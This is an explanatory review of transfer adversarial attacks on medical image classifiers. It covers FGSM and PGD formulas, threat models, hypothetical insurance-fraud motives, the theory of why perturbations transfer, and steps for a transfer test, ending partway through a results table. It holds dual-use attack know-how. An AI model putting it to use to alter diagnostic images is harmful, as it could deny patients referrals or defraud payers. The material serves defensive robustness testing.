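# Transfer of adversarial examples between medical imaging models: how to test for it and why it happens

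## What a transfer attack is

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misreads it. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. An attacker needs access to the model's inner workings to compute the change directly, and outsiders seldom have that access for a medical product. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the change on a different model, one they have trained or downloaded, and then submits the altered image to the target model. The target model often misreads it too. The more often this happens with medical images, the less protection a hospital or manufacturer gets from keeping its model private.

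Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy). Graders rate retinal photographs for this damage on a scale from 0 to 4, and a patient at stage 2 or above should see a specialist. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) used a public set of 88,702 photographs to train neural networks to decide which patients need referral. A neural network is a model whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts. Suppose one of these networks correctly gives a stage-2 photograph a 0.9 probability of needing referral. An attacker then brightens some pixels and darkens others, none by more than 1% of the intensity range. Bortsova and colleagues found changes of that size almost imperceptible, though they judged this by eye themselves and did not run a study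 with clinicians. An ophthalmologist would presumably still grade the photograph as stage 2, but the network's probability can fall below 0.5, and then the patient gets no referral.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and uses it to try to fool a different model, called the target. They don't need the target's weights or its answers to other images, and they send it nothing until the example is finished. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can use them to work out how each pixel affects its answer. In a query attack, the attacker lacks the weights but can send the target chosen images and see its answers.

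Papers often use "black box" for both query attacks and transfer attacks, so a black-box success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) separated black-box attacks that probe the model from those that don't. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) makes the same distinction, and its transfer attacker makes no queries. Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give a particular wrong answer. The two are equivalent for a model that can only answer "refer" or "do not refer".

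### FGSM and PGD on one pixel

Two methods for computing the change turn up in most published tests. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simpler one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),\, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image as a list of pixel intensities, $y$ is its correct label, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the answer of the network $f$ with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the answer moves away from the correct label. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, which training lowered by changing the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the number is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. The sign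 function replaces each positive number with +1 and each negative number with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

So FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could increase it more, as Kurakin and colleagues explain. Small changes can matter because their effects add up across many values. A colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If the loss responds to each with an average slope of 0.0001 (an invented figure) and each moves by 0.02, the loss rises by roughly 0.02 × 786,432 × 0.0001, or about 1.57. With the usual loss for a yes/no task, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, that takes the probability of referral from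 0.9 to about 0.19. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough picture.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_x^{\epsilon}\left\{x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(i)};\theta),\, y)\right)\right\}$$

The index $i$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{clip}_x^{\epsilon}$ moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value back to that limit. The attack increases the loss, but its name refers to descent because it descends the negative of the loss. Some versions start from the clean image, and others start from a random point within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues describe the random start as a significant improvement.

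Now follow one pixel, using the settings of Bortsova and colleagues: intensities from −1 to 1, $\epsilon$ = 0.02 and $\alpha$ = 0.01. The clean pixel is 0.300, so it may end up anywhere from 0.280 to 0.320. The gradients are made up for the example. At the clean image the gradient for this pixel is −0.8. FGSM keeps only the minus sign, subtracts 0.02 and stops at 0.280. A gradient of −0.0008 would have given the same result. PGD starting from the clean image goes like this:

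| Step | Pixel before | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.8 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.290 | −0.3 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.280 | −0.1 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.280 | +0.2 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.290 | +0.4 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.300 | +0.3 | 0.310 | 0.310 |

In step 3 the update would push the pixel outside the allowed range, so clipping brings it back. By step 4 all the other pixels have changed too, which alters the network's response to this one, and the gradient has changed sign. After six steps PGD has made the pixel brighter, whereas FGSM made it darker. Bortsova and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps.

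For a transfer attack, $f$ and $\theta$ in both formulas belong to the surrogate. The target's gradients never enter the calculation.

How much change a budget allows depends on the intensity scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.02 is 1% of the range, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 2% of the range. Awad and colleagues state their budgets on a scale from 0 to 255, so the budget of 16 in their main benchmark is a little over 6% of the range.

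### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every image on every network they studied. Random noise did far less harm. The classifier still got about half of the handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right under computed changes about a sixteenth as large.

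They then fed the examples to other networks. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misread 20.3% of the digits altered to fool a similar network with layers of 200 units. The larger network misread 6.6% of the digits altered to fool the smaller one. Random noise with a larger spread than either set of changes caused no errors in these two networks. Across all the pairs they reported, which included simple linear classifiers, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, so transfer was partial and asymmetric from the start. The method may explain some of the low rates, since the smallest change that fools one network may be too small to fool another. They also saw transfer to networks trained on different images.

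Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack models they could not inspect. They sent synthetic images to the target, recorded only the labels it returned, trained a substitute model on those labels and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these examples. The attack is a hybrid because it uses queries to train the substitute and relies on transfer to fool the target.

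Later that year Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, wrote transferability down as a count:

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}\right|$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $f'$ the target, $X$ a set of representative images and $\delta_x$ the change computed on the surrogate for image $x$. The formula counts the images on which the target changes its answer, whether or not its first answer was right. Attack success rate, a more common measure, is stricter in one respect: it usually covers only images that the target classified correctly when clean, and gives the share that it gets wrong after the attack. Papers differ on the details. In the experiments of Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, neural networks trained on separate sets of digits misread at least 49% of each other's adversarial examples. But the budget was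 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, thirty times the share of the intensity range in the retinal example above.

Handwritten digits are an easy task for small networks, and it was not obvious that transfer would also occur in bigger ones. Liu and colleagues studied this in large image models in 2016, and Bortsova and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that adversarial examples transfer between very different models. By 2018, Kurakin and colleagues had reported that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. In 2025, Awad and colleagues confirmed experimentally that transfer persists across current network designs.

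### Why medical imaging tests usually assume transfer

A security test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. In Bortsova and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants to cause any misclassification, can make subtle changes to the system's input images, and can neither read the target's weights nor query it. The attacker may also not know the target's architecture or its training data. Bortsova and colleagues consider this kind of black-box setting the most realistic one for medical imaging.

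That seems right for most outsiders. Manufacturers have little reason to share their models' weights. A system inside a hospital network may not accept images from outside, and if it does, each submission can leave a record. Papernot and colleagues conceded in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* that making many queries makes an attacker easy to detect.

Building a surrogate is much easier because medical imaging models share a small set of common parts. Many systems use a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small learned filters across the image and combines their outputs to detect features ranging from edges to larger shapes. The main alternative is the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and weighs each patch against all the others. For either type, developers usually start with a network already trained on another, usually larger, dataset (pre-training). This is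 very often ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. They then continue training the network on medical images (fine-tuning). According to *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022), this practice is widespread because medical images are often in short supply.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that this lack of variety could help an attacker build attacks that transfer. Nearly all the most successful methods published by then fine-tuned one of a few ImageNet networks. They also expected developers to publish their architectures, because medicine values peer review and transparency. An attacker can also use public data. Besides the retinal photographs, Bortsova and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue, all publicly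 available.

This assumption does not always hold. If a manufacturer trains its model on private images, an attacker cannot match the training data exactly. Some attackers can also query the target model. For example, a clinic that regularly submits images to an insurer's model learns a little from each approval or refusal.

### Who might gain, and what access they need

The main reason to take these attacks seriously in medicine is financial. Finlayson and colleagues cited a 2011 estimate that put medical fraud in the United States as high as $272 billion a year, and they described several ways image models could become part of it. An insurer might require a model to confirm that a mole looks malignant before it pays for removal, and a dermatologist who earns a fee per procedure could then alter the photographs. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans if a regulator let a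 model measure the tumours. If official rules obliged an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, the insurer could add faint noise to mildly positive photographs to reduce the number of operations.

A fraudster who sends in a photograph of someone else's diseased eye is easier to catch than one who uses an adversarial example. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, the same authors point out, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for duplicates. An adversarial example passes both checks because it is still an image of the right patient. It is also hard to contest in borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis.

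These scenarios are hypothetical, and they depend on insurers and regulators formally using models to help decide payment and approval. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) cited upcoding, the rampant practice of billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as a sign that the incentive already exists. They suggested that adversarial methods could let billing teams upcode more without setting off automated fraud detectors. But they stated that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

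An attacker with a motive and a good surrogate also needs access to the images. FGSM and PGD compute a separate change for each image, so the attacker has to get hold of the digital file and replace it before the target model processes it. A clinic that uploads its own photographs can do this easily. Outsiders would have to break in, and the evidence on how easily they could is mixed. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers. Strangers could read those files, which would help them train a surrogate, but the finding does not show that they could put altered files back. Securing the path from camera to model blocks that step, whether or not the attack transfers.

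## Why an attack made on one model can fool another

A change computed to raise the surrogate's loss fools the target only if it also raises the target's loss enough. A short calculation gives the share of the attack's effect that carries over, and shows that some of it can carry over even when the two models differ on which way to change nearly half the pixels to raise the loss.

### The first-order account

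Write $g_S$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean image and $g_T$ for the gradient of the target's loss. Each holds one slope per pixel. A small change $\delta$ to the image raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta L_T \approx \delta \cdot g_T = \sum_i \delta_i \, g_{T,i}$$

The approximation multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's slope and adds up the results. It is first-order because it uses the slopes at the clean image and leaves out how they vary as the image changes.

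White-box FGSM sets $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_T)$. Every product in the sum is then positive or zero, and the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_{T,i}|$, the most that any change within the budget can achieve. FGSM on the surrogate sets $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_S)$, so the target's loss changes by $\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the share that carries over:

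$$r = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i}}{\sum_i |g_{T,i}|}$$

This ratio lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel where the target's gradient is nonzero, and 0 if agreements and disagreements cancel. At −1, the attack would make the target more confident in the right answer.

For example, consider a four-pixel image where $g_T$ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the surrogate's gradient has signs (+, −, +, −). White-box FGSM gains (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)$\epsilon$ = 1.1$\epsilon$. The transfer attack gains (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1)$\epsilon$ = 0.9$\epsilon$, or 82% as much, because the signs disagree only on the pixel where the target's slope is smallest. If the surrogate instead had the wrong sign only on the first pixel, the gain would be 0.1$\epsilon$, or 9% of the white-box gain.

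A 256 × 256 greyscale image has 65,536 pixels. Suppose the target's slope has the same size at every pixel and the surrogate's signs match the target's at 55% of them. Then 55% of the pixels push the loss up, 45% pull it down, and $r$ is 10%. If a coin flip decided each sign, $r$ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√65,536, or about 0.4%, so 10% is more than 25 standard deviations above the average for random signs. This would help explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that heavy random noise did so much less harm than computed changes.

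These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a medical model. The figure of 25 standard deviations also depends on the signs agreeing or disagreeing independently at each pixel, but the gradients of real networks may well agree or disagree in patches. If the signs matched or differed in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, there would be only 256 independent blocks, the standard deviation would be about 6%, and a ratio of 10% could easily arise by chance.

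Attack success rates can also vary widely for two models with a fixed degree of agreement, depending on the budget and on how many test images lie near the threshold, so a ratio of 10% does not mean a success rate of 10%. In the earlier example with invented slopes, white-box FGSM cut the probability of referral from 0.9 to about 0.19. A transfer attack with $r$ = 82% would cut it to about 0.25, and one with $r$ = 10% only to about 0.77, so the patient would still get the referral. Changing that decision takes a ratio of about 37%. For a photograph with the same slopes but a starting probability of 0.55, a ratio of about 6% would be enough.

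This account becomes less accurate as the change to the image grows. In the PGD example, one pixel's gradient had changed sign by the fourth step, and from then on the gradient at the clean image gave the wrong direction for that pixel. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) state in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that the linear approximation holds for sufficiently small changes, and for larger ones if the model is linear or its loss curves only slightly. They also note that a transfer attack sometimes does more damage than a white-box attack, which a ratio capped at 1 does not allow. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, which can lead the attack to a better solution than the target's own irregular gradients do.

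### Alignment, sensitivity and stability

Demontis and colleagues derived the ratio in a general form. Some attacks cap the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the change to any one pixel. For those, the share that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|_2 \, \|g_T\|_2}$$

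This is the usual measure of gradient alignment. If the surrogate's full gradient in the four-pixel example were (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the cosine would be 0.79. The FGSM value is 0.82 because FGSM ignores the sizes of the surrogate's slopes.

Alignment determines the share of the white-box gain that a transferred attack achieves, but the size of that gain depends on the target. A badly aligned attack can raise the loss more on a target with steep gradients than a well-aligned attack does on a target with shallow ones. Demontis and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the target's gradient. Their third quantity was the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given image changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data. If it changes a lot, the attack has probably climbed a peak that is specific to that surrogate and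 missing from the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already suggested that the methods that best fool the network they are run on may transfer worst.

To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used several kinds of linear and non-linear classifier, including small neural networks, and trained each with weak and with strong regularisation (a penalty on complexity that produces a smoother function). Within each kind, the smoother target had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Attacks made on smoother surrogates transferred better on average, and did about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Across pairs of models, gradient alignment on clean images correlated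 with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error under white-box attack, as the derivation predicts. A second experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

The neural networks tested on digits had two hidden layers of 50 units each. They were far simpler than a CNN that reads chest X-rays, and a deep network's loss may curve much more. Gradient size also ranks models by vulnerability only when they are of the same kind. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

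Another limit of the cosine is that it is the same in both directions, while transfer often isn't. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models in 306 ordered pairs. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16, an older CNN, transferred well to Inception-v2, another CNN, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG models. Alignment alone cannot explain that difference. The target's sensitivity and the surrogate's stability could, because each is a property of a single model, and the models swap roles when the direction of transfer is reversed.

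Alignment is still useful to a manufacturer testing its own product. Computing it requires the target's weights, which an attacker may not have, but takes only one gradient from each model per image and no attack. The manufacturer could use it to choose which of many possible surrogates to test first.

### How close the decision boundaries are

Gradients describe how a model behaves at the clean image, but the target gives a wrong answer only once the image crosses the target's decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the model's answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. They started from a clean image, moved in a straight line and recorded the distance at which each model changed its answer. The difference between two models' distances is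 the gap between their boundaries in that direction.

One experiment with two neural networks trained on handwritten digits moved each image in the direction of an attack on the first network. On average, the first network changed its answer at a distance of 1.64, and the gap between that boundary and the second network's was 0.32. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel intensities from 0 to 1. An attack that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second as well, and the attack in this experiment moved the image by 5. When the second network had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop an attack of that length.

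The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as towards the nearest image of another digit or towards a random point. Tramèr and colleagues found the same for most pairs of logistic regression, support vector machine and neural network, and on malware data. The gaps were much larger for attacks computed on the support vector machine, probably because of how their implementation handled ten classes. Bortsova and colleagues cite similar decision boundaries as the explanation for transfer in their work on medical images.

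However, the attacks here were large. A distance of 5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes each pixel by about 18% of the intensity range, compared with at most 1% in the retinal example. The closeness also varies between networks. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many attack directions at right angles to one another they could find for each image. For two fully connected networks, they found about 44 on the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Two CNNs had much less in common, with about 15 directions found and about 2 transferring. The CNN result is the better guide for medical imaging, which relies on CNNs far more than on fully connected networks.

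### Why separately trained models agree

The cause of close boundaries and aligned gradients is easiest to see in logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient of its loss is therefore a multiple of the same weights at every image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Both subsets show what distinguishes a 3 from a 7, so the models learn similar weights and have similar adversarial examples.

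Part of what transfers between models, including more complex ones, is a property of the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, without using any model's gradient, and shifted every digit a distance of 4 along it. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a CNN, which appears to depend less on this property.

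Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset on which transfer fails. In the original images, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They altered two central pixels to have opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels together, but a linear model cannot use them. Both models remained easy to attack, but adversarial examples made on one no longer fooled the other. Attacks therefore transfer only if both models are vulnerable and depend on the same features. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real one behaves like this.

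What sort of features could ordinary models share that a person never notices? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer. They treat a feature as any function $h$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot h(x)\,\right] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

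It is robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot h(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. For example, a faint texture for which $y \cdot h(x)$ averages 0.1 points slightly towards the right answer. If an attacker can lower that value by 0.3, the average becomes −0.2 and the texture points towards the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so the model learns such textures along with the shapes that people look at.

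The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a deliberately mislabelled training set. The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation to support that label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The second network could not have learned anything about real cats from the perturbations if they had been meaningless quirks of the first network.

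One objection is that the altered images might contain a little ordinary, visible information about their new labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite a later analysis that found a small amount of this in the random version. In another version, they always used the same wrong class for each true class, so a network relying on visible features would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. Several research groups then published comments and rebuttals, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even initial sceptics replicated and largely extended the results.

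The evidence linking non-robust features to transfer is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images computed from a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This fits the idea that those architectures and ResNet-50 rely on the same non-robust features, but it is a correlation across five points. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples have other sources. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them. So some adversarial examples exploit shared features and others exploit quirks of a single model, and nobody has established the proportions for medical images.

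### Same image, different mistakes

If two models rely on the same features, an adversarial example should push both towards the same wrong class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using three datasets with ten classes each. They kept only images that both models classified correctly when clean and that fooled the surrogate after the attack. When the target also misclassified an image, it usually predicted the same wrong class as the surrogate. This happened less often as the distance between the two models' boundaries increased, with a correlation stronger than −0.90 in every case they plotted.

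Even near-identical models can make different mistakes on the same adversarial example. Two networks with the same architecture and the same random starting weights, which differed only in details such as the order of their training images, still gave different wrong answers to around 20% of the adversarial examples from one targeted attack. Larger budgets increased the number of shared mistakes but did not reduce the number of differing ones.

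Waseda and colleagues explain this by supposing that one perturbation can carry features of several classes, and that models weight them differently. They computed perturbations that pushed one network towards one class and a second network towards another, then repeated the mislabelling experiment with each set of labels in turn. New networks generally learned from both sets, which supports the idea, but the results were uneven. In one CIFAR-10 case, a network scored 10.2%, barely above chance, while a different architecture scored 71.0% on the same data.

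They also compared attacks on one surrogate with attacks on two at once, since attacking two should favour features that many models use. With one surrogate, a targeted attack on 5,000 images made the target predict the same wrong class as the surrogate 426 times and a different wrong class 250 times. Adding a second surrogate raised the number of matching errors to 842 and lowered the number of different errors to 216. The attack also became less effective on the original surrogate, as expected if it relied less on features specific to that model.

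This distinction, like the one between targeted and untargeted attacks, applies only to models with more than two possible answers, such as those that grade disease or choose among diagnoses. An attacker who needs one particular diagnosis will succeed less often than the overall error rate suggests, so tests of these models should count the two kinds of error separately.

### Newer theory and a complication

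Recent work has looked for the shared structure inside the networks. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others (superposition). *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit this overlap. If feature $i$ has the internal direction $v_i$, the best change for moving an image from class $j$ to class $k$ depends on inner products such as $v_i^\top (v_k - v_j)$. Rotating every direction by the same matrix $Q$ leaves these unchanged:

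$$(Qv_i)^\top (Qv_k - Qv_j) = v_i^\top Q^\top Q\,(v_k - v_j) = v_i^\top (v_k - v_j)$$

Two models can have quite different internal numbers and still share their best attacks, provided the angles between their features match. The paper then compared models trained from different random seeds. When all the features in the data were correlated, 98% of attacks transferred. This fell to 33% when features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated. Correlations in the data seem to lead models to arrange their features in the same way, instead of each settling on its own arrangement. The result shows only that shared geometry is enough for attacks to transfer in a controlled setting.

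*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) claims in its full title that attacks on a model's internal representations fail to transfer where attacks on its input data succeed. Rotation may also help explain this difference, because a direction in one model's representations need not mean anything in another's, even though both models receive the same pixels.

Awad and colleagues found that attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. This is hard to explain if transfer comes only from non-robust features, because adversarial training discourages models from using them. They mapped the pixels that most influenced each model's answer and found that adversarially trained models relied more on whole objects, while ordinary models relied more on local texture and background. They suggest that object-level features are the ones most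 models share. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the similarity between two models' sensitive regions was near zero unless both had undergone adversarial training, and that transfer was correspondingly weak. Pairs of adversarially trained models shared sensitive regions even across architectures, and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as an attack designed for transfer.

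So whether an attack transfers probably depends on how much both models rely on the features it changes, not on whether those features are fragile or robust.

### Predictions a tester can check

If this is right, anything that leads two models to learn similar features should raise transfer between them. Training on the same images should do this because it exposes both models to the same correlations, including accidental ones. Starting from the same weights should also raise transfer. Bortsova and colleagues hypothesised that pre-trained networks resemble each other because they retain information from ImageNet. A similar architecture should have the same effect because it affects which features a network learns easily. To check any of these factors, a tester has to compare pairs of models that differ only in that respect.

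Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran such a comparison on detectors of manipulated face images. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two pre-training datasets and five sets of training images. They attacked 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their attack success rate is the share of manipulated images that the target classified as manipulated before the attack and as authentic after it.

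All three predictions held, but the size of each effect depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, sharing the exact architecture had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22.34 percentage points. Under the other attack, which optimised each perturbation to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the pre-training dataset added 21.25 points and sharing the training images added 19.03. A test that uses only one attack could therefore rank the factors wrongly.

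Differences between models also gave less protection than one would expect from the average success rates. Across all surrogates other than the target itself, the mean success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. Mamede and colleagues then excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. They counted an image as a success if either attack, made on any remaining surrogate, fooled the target, and the success rate was 64.48%. This is an upper bound because a real attacker without access to the target would not know which surrogate to pick for each image.

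Deepfake detection is not a medical task, and Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their results support the predictions but don't show that alignment is the reason. A manufacturer with access to both models could also test whether it is by computing $r$ on clean images for the same matched pairs. If sharing data or weights raises the attack success rate but leaves $r$ unchanged, the first-order account does not explain the increase.

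## Setting up a transfer test and checking what it measures

Comparing matched pairs of models can show what raises transfer only if the test measures transfer. A target model may make an error on an altered image because it would also have made one on the clean image, or because any noise of that strength would have caused one. To separate these causes from the effect of the attack, a tester should follow these steps in order: state what the attacker wants, knows and can access; record the target's performance on clean images; choose the perturbation budget; run a white-box attack as a baseline; run the transfer attack; repeat it with control noise; and report the results for each pair of models. The 2020 study by Bortsova and colleagues is a good worked example because it includes every step except the white-box baseline.

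### The attacker, the tasks and the models

Readers can check a claim that a model resists attack only if the claim specifies the attacker. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities explicitly. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no published study of medical imaging models that had done so.

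Their threat model, an untargeted attack without weights or queries, also assumes that the altered image goes straight into the network. Many systems crop and rescale a photograph first, as Bortsova and colleagues did when they prepared their data. An attacker who can only replace the original file needs a change that still works after cropping and rescaling, so a manufacturer running a transfer test should insert the altered image at the point an attacker could reach.

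The attacker's goal also determines which errors to count. The insurer that Finlayson and colleagues imagined gains only when the model classifies a diseased eye as healthy, so a test of that scenario should attack only images of diseased eyes.

Bortsova and colleagues ran the same experiments on three tasks. The first was to classify retinal photographs of 512 × 512 pixels by whether the patient should be referred for diabetic retinopathy. The second was to detect 14 findings, several of which could appear in one image, on chest X-rays of 256 × 256 pixels. The third was to classify patches of lymph node tissue by whether the centre contained cancer that had spread from the breast. The test sets held 10,644 photographs, 25,596 X-rays and 32,768 patches.

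They divided the remaining images for each task into two roughly equal halves, d1 and d2, and kept all of a patient's images in the same half. Each half had about 39,000 photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 patches, depending on the task. If a photograph of a patient's left eye were in d1 and one of the right eye in d2, a surrogate trained on d2 would be trained on an image very similar to one in the target's training data. This would make transfer between supposedly different datasets look stronger than it is.

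The networks were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, two CNN designs that other groups had already used successfully on these tasks. Bortsova and colleagues chose the budget using only networks trained from random weights on d1. They later kept that budget fixed while varying the training data and starting weights.

### Clean performance and the budget

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a yes/no task, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means every healthy image scores above every diseased one. For the X-rays, they averaged the AUC over the labels.

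They then ran FGSM and PGD with six budgets on an intensity scale from −1 to 1. Each AUC below is the average over the four surrogate-target pairings of the two architectures. The shuffled rows show the results for the control noise.

| Task and noise | Clean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, FGSM | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
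| Retina, FGSM shuffled | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Retina, PGD | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Chest X-ray, FGSM | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Chest X-ray, FGSM shuffled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Chest X-ray, PGD | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lymph node, FGSM | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
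| Lymph node, FGSM shuffled | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Lymph node, PGD | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

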